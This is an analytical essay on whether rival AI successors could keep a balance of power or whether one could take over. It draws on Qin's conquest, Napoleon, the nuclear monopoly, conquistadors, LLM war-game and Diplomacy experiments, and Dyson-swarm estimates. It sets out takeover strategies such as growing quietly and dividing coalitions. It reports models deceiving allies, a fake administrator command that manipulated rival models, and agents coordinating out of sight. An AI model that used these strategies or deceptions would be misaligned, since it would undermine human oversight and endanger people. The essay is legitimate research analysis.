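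Balancing can fail because threatened states often leave the fighting to others, and some join the stronger side for a share of the spoils. It may also be unclear which power is the most dangerous, and an alliance against one can help another to dominate. Copying a rival's reforms is difficult because the reforms threaten powerful people at home. Haym and Motin (2025) argue that states with a long history of weakness copy foreign practices faster than states used to dominance, and that this is why Meiji Japan modernised its government while Qing China failed to.

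New states from outside have often kept a balance of power from collapsing. An expanding empire gains new neighbours, who organise to resist it, and Russia and the United States entered European politics in time to check states in central Europe. AI successors that held the whole Earth would have no such outsiders unless someone built a new AI or a settlement in space grew strong enough to intervene.

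*Cycles of Rise and Fall, Upsweeps and Collapses* describes how many small bands, tribes and chiefdoms merged into far fewer, larger polities over 12,000 years, with frequent declines along the way. Bostrom gave this trend as a reason to expect a singleton, though it has not yet produced one, even for a generation.

### How Qin conquered China

Between 656 and 221 BC, China consisted of independent states that exchanged envoys, marked their borders and formed alliances. For three centuries they behaved as Waltz would expect. An alliance led by Qi checked the southern state of Chu in 656 BC, and Jin checked it again in 632. Wu captured Chu's capital in 506 BC, overextended itself and fell to its neighbour Yue in 473. When Wei attacked Zhao and Han in the fourth century BC, Qi intervened and defeated Wei.

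In *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004), the political scientist Hui asks why this system ended in conquest while Europe's did not. Her answer begins with the reforms that Qin, a weak western state that had lost land to Wei, introduced from 356 BC. Qin replaced nobles with officials chosen on merit and built an administration that reached down to individual households. It gave land to all registered men, conscripted them, and taxed almost everything they produced above subsistence. Other states had tried most of these measures, but Qin applied them more thoroughly.

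Before the reforms, Qin started 11 of the 161 wars that involved great powers. Afterwards it started 51 of 95 and won 47 of those 51. As a crude estimate, odds of 47 to 4 imply a decisiveness exponent of about 2.2 if Qin was usually three times as strong as its opponent, and about 1.5 if it was five times as strong. Both are in the range where a lead reinforces itself, but the true figure was probably lower because Qin chose when and whom to attack.

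Other states responded to Qin's 51 wars with only eight alliances. Qin defeated or broke up five of them, and the other three beat it, but not decisively. Its six rivals fought one another in 27 of the 95 wars, which gave Qin chances to seize land while they were busy. Until 288 BC Qi was at least as strong as Qin, so Qin did not look like the main danger and could turn the idea of an alliance against Qi. When an allied attack crushed Qi in 284 BC, the other states were already much weaker.

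Qin also worked to divide its enemies. In 312 BC it offered Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* is about half a kilometre) to abandon its alliance with Qi. Chu accepted, but Qin handed over only six *li*. Chu launched two badly planned campaigns in revenge without help from Qi, and lost both. After failing for two years to defeat Zhao, Qin bribed officials there to have Zhao's best commander dismissed, and won a crushing victory in 260 BC.

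In the simple model of three successors, a threatened power can always find a partner as long as no power has more than half the total strength. Qin did not reach half of the territory until about 257 BC, so for a century the states it attacked had potential partners with good reason to help. Those partners usually preferred a quick gain at a neighbour's expense. The outcome was still open in 247 BC, when an alliance under a single commander drove Qin's army back to the Yellow River. Qin then paid to spread a rumour that the commander wanted his king's throne. The king dismissed him, and no effective alliance formed again. Hui regards unification as more or less inevitable only after that.

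Qin lay on the western edge of the system, and distance slowed it but did not stop it. It took the nearest land first and used each gain as a base for the next. It also killed defeated soldiers in large numbers so that its enemies could not rebuild their armies. Once its rivals were small enough, it abandoned this gradual approach and conquered all six between 230 and 221 BC.

The same thing happened in Japan as in China. The Scholar's Stage's *Darwin and War in Ancient China, Sengoku Japan, and Early Modern Europe* describes how, in fifteenth- and sixteenth-century Japan, massed infantry replaced small aristocratic forces, governments centralised and the number of states fell. Japan came under one ruler around 1600.

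### Why nobody conquered Europe

European states fought just as persistently. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* lists sixteen cases in the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. Most involved European states, and twelve ended in war. None left one state ruling all the others.

Hui attributes this more to the weakness of the states that tried to dominate Europe than to Europe's skill at balancing. France and the Habsburgs, the main contenders after 1495, hired mercenaries, borrowed on ruinous terms and sold public offices to pay for their wars. The mercenaries mutinied when the money ran out, and the loans and sales reduced future revenue. Neither side could decisively defeat the other, and wars often ended with little changed. Hui thinks this was partly chance. In the fifteenth century Charles VII of France created a standing army and raised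 taxes sharply, and if his successors had continued these policies, one state might have absorbed the rest of Europe, as happened in China.

The French Revolution finally brought mass conscription, national taxation and promotion on merit, and by 1810 Napoleon was close to dominating the continent. But he depended on allies, as Qin never had. He raised 600,000 troops to invade Russia in 1812, and allies supplied about half of them. Qin had sent 600,000 against Chu from its own population, even though all the warring Chinese states together had about 20 million people and France alone had perhaps 25 million. Because Napoleon might later need a defeated enemy as an ally, he could not destroy the armies he beat, and Prussia, Austria and Russia rebuilt theirs and turned on him. Britain, which was rich and good at borrowing, paid others to fight. France's reforms were also so new that the threat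 was obvious, whereas Qin's had looked for decades like a weak state's attempt to recover.

Some scholars say that Napoleon overreached and that balancing had little to do with his defeat. Hui replies that anyone who wants to rule everyone must eventually attack neutrals and former allies, so what matters is how well they prepare for it. She also rejects geography as an explanation, because China has mountain ranges and great rivers too. Her argument about geography is less convincing for Britain, which could finance Napoleon's enemies from behind a sea that his army could not cross. But seas do not always prevent conquest. Kaufman and colleagues observe that the Aegean hampered Persia's expansion into Greece, while Rome used the Mediterranean as its main transport route.

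An AI successor that built its own factories and machines would not need allies to supply its forces, so it would resemble Qin more than Napoleon. But if its strength jumped publicly, its rivals would recognise the threat as quickly as Napoleon's did. A successor that grew quietly while the others feared a different rival more would be in the best position to absorb the rest.

### The American nuclear monopoly

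From July 1945 until the Soviet Union's first test in August 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. Its leaders knew they would lose this advantage, which in Fearon's and Powell's terms gave them a motive for preventive war, and some people said so openly. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought that a realistic America would destroy any country's ability to make such weapons if it did not fully trust that country. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking the Soviet Union early. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed threatening it with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy.

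President Truman did not do it, partly because the weapons were not yet strong enough. The United States had about nine bombs in the middle of 1946, thirteen a year later and fifty in 1948. A trained team needed about two days to assemble each one, and only some thirty bombers could carry them. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that the planned attack on 70 Soviet cities might kill 2.7 million people and cut industrial capacity by 30 to 40%. The committee concluded that the attack would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into western Europe. American forces had shrunk from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million two years later, far too few to occupy the Soviet Union. The bombers also had to fly from bases in allied countries, which the Soviet army could threaten.

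Americans' beliefs also discouraged a preventive war. In July 1949 their intelligence agencies still thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was 1953, so a decision did not seem urgent. Many officials found a surprise attack abhorrent. NSC 68, a major strategy review in 1950, rejected preventive war because Americans would find it repugnant and because bombing alone would not force the Kremlin to give in.

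Bostrom's argument that an AI would lack human inhibitions applies to the moral objection, and perhaps to the complacency about time, but not to the shortage of bombs and soldiers. The American nuclear monopoly is therefore poor evidence that a leading AI would hold back, but better evidence that the first version of a powerful weapon may not be decisive. In terms of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's rule, the United States needed longer to prepare an adequate attack than the Soviet Union needed to end the monopoly. A successor that could build thousands of weapons in weeks might be ready to attack before its rivals caught up.

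### Mexico and Peru

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and two years later he held the ruins of the Aztec capital. Francisco Pizarro marched into the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 men and captured its ruler, Atahualpa, by ambushing him at a meeting. A Qin general had used the same tactic on a commander from Wei in 341 BC.

These conquests challenge the view, implied by Christiano's arithmetic about billion-dollar projects, that a would-be ruler must first grow stronger than everyone else combined. Kokotajlo calls this model simplistic in a 2020 talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*. He had made his case in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, which argues that modest advantages in technology and strategy probably let the Spaniards win despite being vastly outnumbered. If so, an AI with a modest lead and few resources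 might do something similar.

About 98% of Cortés's army consisted of native allies, above all from Tlaxcala, a state that the Aztecs had fought for generations. Pizarro arrived just as a civil war between Atahualpa and his brother was ending, and he too found local support. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, explains the Aztec collapse in terms of hegemony and defection, and warns that Spanish chroniclers rewrote the conquest as a just war and belittled the people they described. On this reading, a coalition defeated the strongest power, as Millidge would expect, but the Spanish, who were few and newly arrived, then took power over their own allies. The Tlaxcalans kept some privileges but became subjects of Spain.

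Disease is the main objection to the analogy. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed the emperor who had just driven the Spaniards out, along with a large part of the population. It may also have reached Peru ahead of Pizarro. Kokotajlo answers with his third case, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized major ports around the Indian Ocean in the same period without help from epidemics. But Albuquerque did not overthrow empires of comparable size, so his success does not show how far Cortés and Pizarro would have got against healthy defenders. An AI might engineer a plague against humans, but a plague could not infect a rival AI, which would have no body.

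The Aztecs drove Cortés out of their city in 1520, but they could not cross the ocean to Cuba or Spain to stop him returning with reinforcements. A successor with a base that its rivals cannot reach would likewise be able to attack again after several defeats, and would need to win only once.

Distance then made the conquests hard to govern, because orders from Spain took months to arrive. Rival Spaniards murdered Pizarro in 1541, and his brother led a rebellion that the Crown put down only in 1548. Spain still kept both countries for nearly three centuries.

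### Limits on human empires

Rulers can hold only as much land as their messages, officials and soldiers can cover. Kaufman and colleagues list better communication and administration among the main reasons empires have grown. A signal now crosses the Earth in a fraction of a second. An AI successor could also appoint copies of itself as governors, while a king had to trust nobles with ambitions of their own.

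Human rulers also die. Qin's first emperor taxed and conscripted his subjects so heavily that many had little to lose by rebelling, and revolts broke out after his death. The dynasty was gone by 206 BC, fifteen years after it had united China. But its system of government survived, and the Han dynasty used it to reunite the empire, so the single state lasted far longer than the family that created it. An AI does not age, and an army of machines might not mutiny, so one AI could probably rule for longer than human dynasties have, if its copies stayed loyal to it.

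The same human weaknesses helped conquerors win in the first place. Qin exploited greedy kings, corrupt ministers and generals whose rulers distrusted them. AI successors might notice a growing threat sooner than Qi or Zhao did and put their forces under a joint command that nobody could bribe. If so, it may be harder for one of them to conquer the others one by one than history suggests.

None of these states had a rival that could double in strength in a month, or rebuild from hidden copies after the kind of defeat Qin inflicted.

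## Experiments with present AI systems: war games, contests and observed cooperation

The historical stand-ins for AI successors are all human rulers, but experiments can test AI systems themselves. Researchers instruct language models to act as governments, generals or firms, and set them against each other many times under controlled conditions. These models are programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next.

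The instructions also set the model's goals. A model playing the leader of a declining superpower may escalate because it is pursuing that leader's aims, or because such a leader would escalate in a story, and its moves look the same either way. The model also loses nothing if its simulated country is destroyed. These experiments are therefore better evidence of which conditions make conflict more likely than of how likely conflict would be between AI successors.

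### Simulated crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), an early study of this kind, simulated eight countries, each run by a copy of the same model. For 14 turns the countries exchanged messages and chose among 27 actions, from trade agreements to a full nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three opening scenarios (neutral, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 150 games. They scored every action for severity, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike.

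In the neutral scenario, the average escalation score of countries run by GPT-3.5 rose from 10 to 26. No model de-escalated significantly over the 14 turns in any scenario, and military strength rose in all of them. Nuclear strikes were rare except in games played by GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches models to follow instructions and avoid harm. They made up about 7% of its actions, and it justified one with the words "We have it! Let's use it." GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched a nuclear strike, and GPT-3.5 launched about one per game among several hundred actions.

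One country run by GPT-3.5 attacked another because the other had just acquired nuclear weapons, much as Powell's theory of preventive war predicts. But that argument was probably in the model's training data. Rivera and colleagues suspect that models escalate partly because scholars write much more about how wars escalate than about how they stop. Some countries' descriptions also included the aim of changing the world order, so even the neutral scenario contained a conflict.

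Two years later, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used stronger models and a tighter design. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear superpowers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, each side forecast the other's move, announced its own and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a choice with a more violent one, to imitate an accident, and told only the side whose choice it had changed.

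At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because accidents escalated less extreme choices by GPT-5.2. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear moves, which ranged from signals to strikes. No player picked any of the eight options that meant conceding something, even when it was losing.

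Threats were more likely to work when the model making them had already shown that it would follow through. GPT-5.2 had the larger nuclear arsenal in its open-ended games but lost all four against the other models, because its opponents had learned that it would hold back. When the scenario set a deadline, it won six of eight games. In one of these it showed restraint for 18 turns and attacked on the nineteenth, just after its opponent had cited that record as a reason not to expect a nuclear strike. If AI successors behaved like this, a long peace would be poor evidence that one of them would stay peaceful once it thought time was running out.

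Two features of the design encouraged escalation. Players could win with a nuclear strike, unlike in a mutual destruction standoff, and two games ended that way at the deadline. Some scenarios also included a warning to a rising power that its opportunity might not come again, and in every game of that type, players argued for acting before the opportunity passed.

Much larger tests by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, and the company Scale AI seem to contradict Payne. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to advise a real country in 151 short scenarios, about half of them crises. The researchers varied the country and wording to make 9,514 questions and put each one to every model five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the crises, the models recommended using nuclear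 weapons in less than 2% of answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of its games with Payne and recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. Part of the reason for the difference is that the first figure counts whole games and the second counts single answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a player with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them in 28% of games of that length. The rest of the difference probably arises because a game, unlike a single question, has an opponent who hits back, can put the player in a losing position, and offers a victory to gain. AI successors would face each other over many decisions, so in this respect Payne's games are the closer comparison.

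But the models' choices in the larger study were also unstable. The models gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the crisis questions. On 24% of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. Changing only the country raised the share of nuclear threats and strikes from 10% for the United States to 31% for North Korea. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English, the language used in all of Payne's games.

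Twenty-one games cannot establish a fixed disposition in systems this changeable. A much more capable system might be more consistent, but not necessarily more peaceful. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model in Jensen's crises, and it had both the highest rate of choosing not to escalate (58% of answers) and the highest rate of choosing nuclear use (1.9%).

The questions about arms control are relevant to whether AI successors could agree on a treaty. Gemini and the Chinese model GLM refused to cooperate with agreements limiting nuclear weapons about 70% of the time. When the researchers repeated a sample of questions with "None of the above" as an extra option, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers on arms control, and all 14 proposed conditional cooperation. Some of the refusals may therefore have been objections to an unconditional promise, which a careful AI should also avoid making,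 according to bargaining theory.

### What makes players strike first

Simpler games can isolate a single cause. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, told copies of a model that in each period they could attack or do nothing, and that the first attack would end the game. The best result for a player was to attack while the other did nothing. Peace came second, a mutual attack third, and suffering an attack without attacking came last. Four models played 20 games under each of four conditions:

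| Condition | Games that ended in war | Average peaceful periods before a war |
|---|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length | 65% | 0.02 |
| Three players, unknown length | 81% | 0.5 |
| Two players who know there are ten periods | 100% | 1.7 |
| Two players who can send messages | 42.5% | 0.03 |

Adding a third player made war more common, but the others may not have become more aggressive, because any one player can start a war. If each player had the same independent chance of attacking, a war rate of 65% with two players would rise to 79% with three.

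A known ending had a stronger effect. If both players expect an attack in the last period, neither has a reason to hold back in the period before it, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the first. AI successors could likewise lose their reason to hold back if they all expected one of them to finish a decisive weapon by a certain date.

Messages reduced war by about a third, although promises were not binding. This is a larger reduction than Fearon's theory of bluffing would suggest. Perhaps the models give promises more weight than the theory predicts because they learned from human conversation, or because their developers trained them to be agreeable. AI successors might stop doing so after being cheated a few times.

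In *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026), 15 newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, fought 54 two-player matches on a small map. Each model could see only the area near its own units and buildings. A player could win by destroying the enemy's base with tanks or by gathering enough uranium to launch a nuclear bomb. About 85% of the matches ended with one side launching a bomb. One match ended in peace, and none ended in mutual destruction. Every match was over by turn 23, although the rules allowed 80 turns.

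Ricci attributes this mostly to the rules. Uranium stocks and launches were secret, and a bomb ended the match, so the victim could strike back only if it happened to launch on the same turn. The matches therefore resemble the race in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, where one power wins by being ready first. They provide no evidence about how rivals would behave if they could strike back.

The scoring also explains why the players sent many messages but almost never made a deal. A victory was worth three points, a draw one and a defeat nothing. For a player with an even chance of winning, fighting was worth 1.5 points on average and peace only one. In Fearon's terms, the players had no bargaining range, because war destroyed nothing that counted towards the score. A player could also surrender for half a point, but this was better than continuing to fight only if the player's chance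 of winning was below one in six.

### Coalitions and leaders

The board game Diplomacy, unlike a two-player game, can test Millidge's prediction that weaker powers will unite against the strongest. Seven countries compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe in 1901, and the first to hold 18 wins. The players negotiate, write their orders in secret and reveal them together. Luck plays no part, and a player often needs an ally's support to dislodge an enemy.

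In *AI Diplomacy*, a 2025 project by the technology publisher Every, 18 AI models played the board game Diplomacy, seven at a time. According to Firstpost's *What if chatbots do the diplomacy?*, OpenAI's o3 won most of 15 games, largely by deception. In one game it persuaded Claude to desert its ally, Gemini 2.5 Pro, for the sake of a four-way draw, then eliminated Claude and won.

In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled version, in which each model played France 20 times against six copies of a small model. As a player gained supply centres, its relations with the others usually became worse. The paper describes this in one place as the growing player coming to see everyone else as an enemy, and in another as a change in the others' feelings towards the growing player, which is the only one of the two that would be a sign of balancing.

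Hostility did not reliably stop a leader. When the researchers rewrote a small model's instructions to demand constant attack, it won nine out of ten games as France, up from three. Its rivals had good reason to combine against it but failed to do so effectively. Small models play Diplomacy badly, so the rivals may have lacked skill that stronger systems would have.

A coalition also needs members who keep their promises. Four models that Duffy and colleagues tracked broke between 35% and 51% of theirs. They usually kept promises to stay neutral but broke between 60% and 78% of their promises to support another player or attack together, the kind a coalition depends on. If three allies each independently keep such a promise a third of the time, all three will join only one attack in 27 on average. Some of the broken promises were probably mistakes, since the game rejected between 6% and 14%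 of the models' orders as invalid.

In another experiment, every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, and the model playing Turkey had one round of negotiation to change their minds. Lying to a rival improved its attitude toward Turkey 11% of the time, while a message containing a fake administrator's command to obey did so 31% of the time. The rivals were all copies of one small model, and a stronger system might ignore such a crude trick. A subtler version would let a leader break up an alliance without offering its members anything. It would also be a mild form of mind control, which Fearon acknowledged as an exception when he defended nuclear deterrence.

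*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a study of more than 1,100 games based on the board game Risk. Four players fought over 12 territories. To win, each had to conquer two target regions that only it knew. Players could make private agreements, but nothing enforced them. AI agents kept about 70% of their agreements and human players kept 65%, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest players, apparently lied selectively. It kept 78% of its agreements but tried to deceive its partner in 31% of negotiations, compared with 20% for the average agent.

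Alliances affected who won, even though nothing enforced them. Agents that could not negotiate while the others did won 12% of their games, compared with 22% for ordinary agents. Agents told to deceive when necessary won 33%. The study is less informative about whether players gang up on a leader, because secret goals and a limited view of the map made it hard to tell who was about to win.

*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) reports that most studies have used two-player games, leaving larger alliances little studied. Its 2,400 trials suggest that the right instructions can make AI coalitions significantly more stable. If so, the broken promises in Diplomacy may result partly from how researchers instructed the players.

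All these games have one winner by rule, but a real coalition of AI successors could settle for containing the leader. Its members would also be fighting for their survival, whereas a defeated player loses only the game. No promise in the games can be enforced, but AI successors might be able to inspect each other's code or bind themselves to a treaty.

### Copies of the same system

The number of rival powers depends on whether copies of one AI count as one party. In August 2026 the evaluation organisation METR reported that many agents from a single developer had worked together without being told to. If this is typical, the number of rivals may be closer to the number of developers than to the number of running systems.

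Yet copies of the same model have fought each other in war games when researchers put them on opposite sides. All eight countries in each of Rivera's games ran on the same model, but they built up their armies against one another. When Payne set Claude against itself, the game reached the nuclear level on turn 4 and ended in a knockout on turn 7. But two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling.

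Chupilkin's games are a more precise test, because both players were the same model with nearly identical instructions. In the basic version, 65% of games ended in war, and in about half of those wars, or roughly a third of all games, only one copy attacked. The argument that near copies can safely hold back because they will choose alike is therefore unreliable for present models, whose answers vary from one attempt to the next.

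The two kinds of evidence are compatible, because the war games gave each copy a separate country to defend and ranked the outcomes so that one could gain at the other's expense. Copies without separate interests have much less to fight over. An AI successor made of many copies might hold together while they shared a goal, and split if some gained control of their own resources.

Outsiders might not be able to tell which copies were working together. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, argue that individually safe agents can form an unsafe group, and that their coordination can be indistinguishable from ordinary conversation, even to someone who reads every message. Much of their work anticipates threats that are not yet common. Hidden coordination would be a serious problem for a balance of power, since a successor might join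 what it thought was a coalition of four against one and find that two of its allies were working with the enemy.

Different agents can also cooperate when the game rewards it. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), models shared a network's capacity in one game and acted as competing firms in another. Over several rounds, they tended to cooperate instead of settling at the Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only its own choice. But *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) reports that when resources are scarce, stronger models can produce worse results for the group. The Sun's light is plentiful by today's standards, but it would be scarce for AI successors that all wanted as much as possible.

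### Attack and defence in cyberspace

The crisis games include cyberattacks only as one option on a list, if at all, but cyberattacks could be the main weapon in a conflict between AI successors. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments that cyberspace favours attackers, nine that it favours defenders and 48 other claims about cyber conflict, and considered how AI might change each one. Lohn identified 44 likely effects but found no overall answer to whether AI will help attackers or defenders more.

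The balance between offense and defense is hard to assess partly because it can refer to cost, damage, the temptation to attack or the power to coerce, which may not change together. Even cost is uncertain, since estimates for offensive operations differ by a factor of up to a million. Ground warfare at least has a rule of thumb that an attacker needs three times the defender's forces.

The opposing arguments that an attacker needs only one success and that it must get through every defence apply to different kinds of attack. If a successor has 100 computers and each has a 1% chance of being breached, an attacker gets into at least one 63% of the time. If the attacker wants a particular machine behind five barriers, each of which stops half of all attempts, it succeeds 3% of the time. Spying and petty sabotage are like the first case. A strike that must disable a rival's weapons before the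 rival can retaliate is more like the second. Cyberspace could therefore favour attackers in daily skirmishes without offering a safe way to eliminate a rival.

Several of the attacker and defender advantages that Lohn lists would matter less between AI successors than between people. Lohn counts attackers' illegitimacy as an advantage for defenders, but it would mean little with no law above the successors. Lohn also counts defenders' greater bureaucracy as an advantage for attackers, but an AI running its own networks might avoid it. A defender would still choose the layout of its own systems and could watch everything inside them, but it would also still have to keep them running, so a hurried repair that shut down a power station would help the attacker.

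Some of the 48 other claims that Jason Healey, Robert Jervis and Divyam Nandrajog assembled bear directly on whether one successor could win. Cyberweapons are likely to be first-strike weapons, and surprise matters more in cyberwar than in other kinds of war. Both would worsen the problem of Fearon's gunslingers. But superiority in cyberspace is fleeting, and a side that loses its tools can quickly make new ones. A successor that broke into its rivals' computers would therefore have to turn that access into something more permanent, such as control of their factories, before they recovered.

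Lohn's conclusions are judgements about arguments, and Lohn calls them preliminary. Contests in which AI agents attack and defend working servers can test some of these arguments quantitatively, but the results depend heavily on how the organisers score them. Suppose a server has ten flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find any given flaw 80% of the time, independently. The attacker can use a flaw only if it finds the flaw and the defender does not, which happens 16% of the time. Defence looks much stronger if the organisers score each flaw separately, since the defender is safe in 84% of cases, but attack looks much stronger if they score whether the attacker gets in at all, which happens 83% of the time.

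A contest server also has to stay online to score points, whereas a successor could control its retaliation from computers that are not connected to any network. It would lose some speed and convenience, but a rival would have to reach those computers physically to disable them.

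## Engineering estimates: whether control of Earth gives control of the solar system

A successor that controlled all of Earth would still have very little of the solar system's energy. The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts, and Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of that. A rival that collected sunlight in space could in principle become far more powerful. Control of Earth therefore leads to control of the solar system only if the winner gets into space first or can stop everyone else from doing so.

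### Stone's three contests

Jordan Stone describes three chances for one power to settle the long-term future. The first is to dominate the Earth's resources, probably through the most capable AI or self-replicating machines. If nobody manages that, the contest moves to the Sun's energy, which a Dyson swarm would capture. If several powers end up sharing the Sun, the contest moves to the other stars.

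Stone estimates a 70% chance that the contest for the Earth settles matters, a 30% chance that the contest for the Sun does, and almost no chance that it is left to the stars. This implies that when the Earth does not settle matters, the Sun almost always does. If the contest for the Sun produced a lasting result only six times in ten, the chance left for the stars would be 12%. Stone expresses less confidence in the discussion than in the figures, leaving open whether several powers could share the Sun's energy.

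Stone argues that the Sun matters more than other stars by comparing two imagined rivals. One uses its resources to send a ship to Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, where machines would build a swarm. The other builds a swarm around the Sun and soon has enough energy to send ships to thousands of stars. It can also block the laser that the first rival's ship needs to reach full speed or to slow down. A ship with its own rockets wouldn't need the laser, but Stone thinks it would struggle to arrive in much less than a century.

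### How a Dyson swarm would grow

Solar collectors power machines that mine and refine rock to make more collectors, which power more mining. Stone would start with asteroids, while Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, started with Mercury, which is rich in metal and close to the Sun.

The calculation begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. A third of the sunlight becomes useful power, and a tenth of that power is used to launch material into space, which takes about 9 million joules per kilogram. Half the material is suitable for collectors, which weigh 3.9 kilograms per square metre, and turning rock into collectors in the right orbit takes five years. On these assumptions, the first panels launch about 33 kilograms a second, enough for some 130 square kilometres of collectors a year, or more than 600 over five years.

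Mercury is fully dismantled after 31 years and 85 days, with most of it removed in the last four years. Processing the final load takes another five years, for a total of about 36. A sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun has an area of 4.2 × 10<sup>16</sup> square kilometres, so the swarm has to double about 55 times, or once every eight months on average. Stone, replying to a comment, treats the five-year processing time as the doubling time, but it is only a delay. If the swarm doubled every five years, it would take almost three centuries to finish.

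| Time to double | From one square kilometre to a full swarm | Advantage from starting six months earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 276 years | 1.07 times |
| 1 year | 55 years | 1.4 times |
| 8 months | 37 years | 1.7 times |
| 1 month | 4.6 years | 64 times |
| 10 days | 18 months | about 300,000 times |

Older designs for industry in space are slow. *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2016) models machines on the Moon that build a new generation of machines every two years. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) proposes a factory run by astronauts, and argues that it could grow into a large colony within two decades if it doubled in less than a year. Twenty yearly doublings would make it a million times larger. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (Smith, 2021) describes a swarm of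 5.5 billion satellites around Mars that would need fifty years to match the power humanity used in 2019.

Estimated growth is much faster on Earth. The physicist Damon Binder calculates in *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power* that an economy using present production methods, with robots in place of workers, could double about every seven months, or every seventeen months if it ran on solar power. A solar grid redesigned to be copied quickly, with panels that last only a year, could double in ten days to a month, though Binder acknowledges that factories for chips and robots might not keep up. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Forethought also expects physical labour eventually to double in days or weeks. But these figures depend on Earth's mines, air and water, which a first factory on an asteroid would not have.

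Even a partial swarm that caught 0.1% of the Sun's light would receive 3.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> watts, about 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> times the roughly 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> watts that humanity uses. Stone's figure of 700 million times would be right if the collectors turned only about 4% of the light into power. With Armstrong and Sandberg's efficiency of one third, the figure is about 7 billion. To reach 0.1%, the swarm has to complete 45 of its 55 doublings. If it doubles every eight months, that takes 30 years, and the remaining 99.9% takes less than seven more.

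The 31-year schedule doesn't account for heat. Towards the end, much of the Sun's output would be arriving at Mercury. In *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, the blogger thequantummilkman calculates that the Sun's full output would heat the planet to about 97,000 kelvin. The most heat-resistant solid known melts at around 4,000 kelvin. If the launch machinery could work at 2,000 kelvin and half the power became heat, Mercury would take about 800 years to dismantle. At 4,000 kelvin it would still take about 50 years.

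Heat matters less for the contest between rivals than for the finished swarm. By the time Mercury reached 2,000 kelvin, it would be taking in about 800 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so its owner would have overtaken any rival on Earth long before heat slowed the work. The owner could also mine asteroids, which are spread out and cool more easily. Sandberg has since come to prefer a swarm of thin foil that would need only the largest asteroids. Iron foil a thousandth of a millimetre thick, with enough area for a full sphere at Mercury's distance, would have about a seventh of the mass of the asteroid belt.

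Armstrong and Sandberg also give energy figures that bear on Stone's judgement about the stars. One of their probes is a 35-tonne ship that travels at half the speed of light, slows itself with a fission rocket and delivers a 30-gram machine that can copy itself. Launching it takes about 10<sup>21</sup> joules if half the energy is wasted, which is 20 months of humanity's present energy use. Binder estimates that solar panels covering all the Earth's land would produce about 6 × 10<sup>15</sup> watts. A successor with that output could supply the launch energy in two days, so it could send probes to other stars before anyone had a swarm.

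If the self-copying machine had to weigh 500 tonnes, their upper limit, the launch would take about 17 million times as much energy. The same successor would need about 86,000 years to supply that energy, and Stone's order of contests would be right. Nobody knows which weight is closer to the truth. According to Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), hardly anyone has tried to estimate how long a given number of AIs would take to build technologies like these.

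### The advantage of starting first

Stone argues that a small head start could settle the contest for the Sun, because this kind of growth looks small for decades and then becomes overwhelming. In Stone's example, the first mover has about five times as much energy as the second near the end. If the amount mined grows a hundredfold in the last four years, that is a lead of about seventeen months.

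A rival could make up for a late start by spending more, but only for a short time. By Stone's figures, a first mover's collectors cover about 80 times their original area after four years and 150 times after five. If the first mover had spent $500 million on its first collectors, a rival four years behind would have to spend $40 billion to catch up, and might be unable to build and launch that much hardware at any price.

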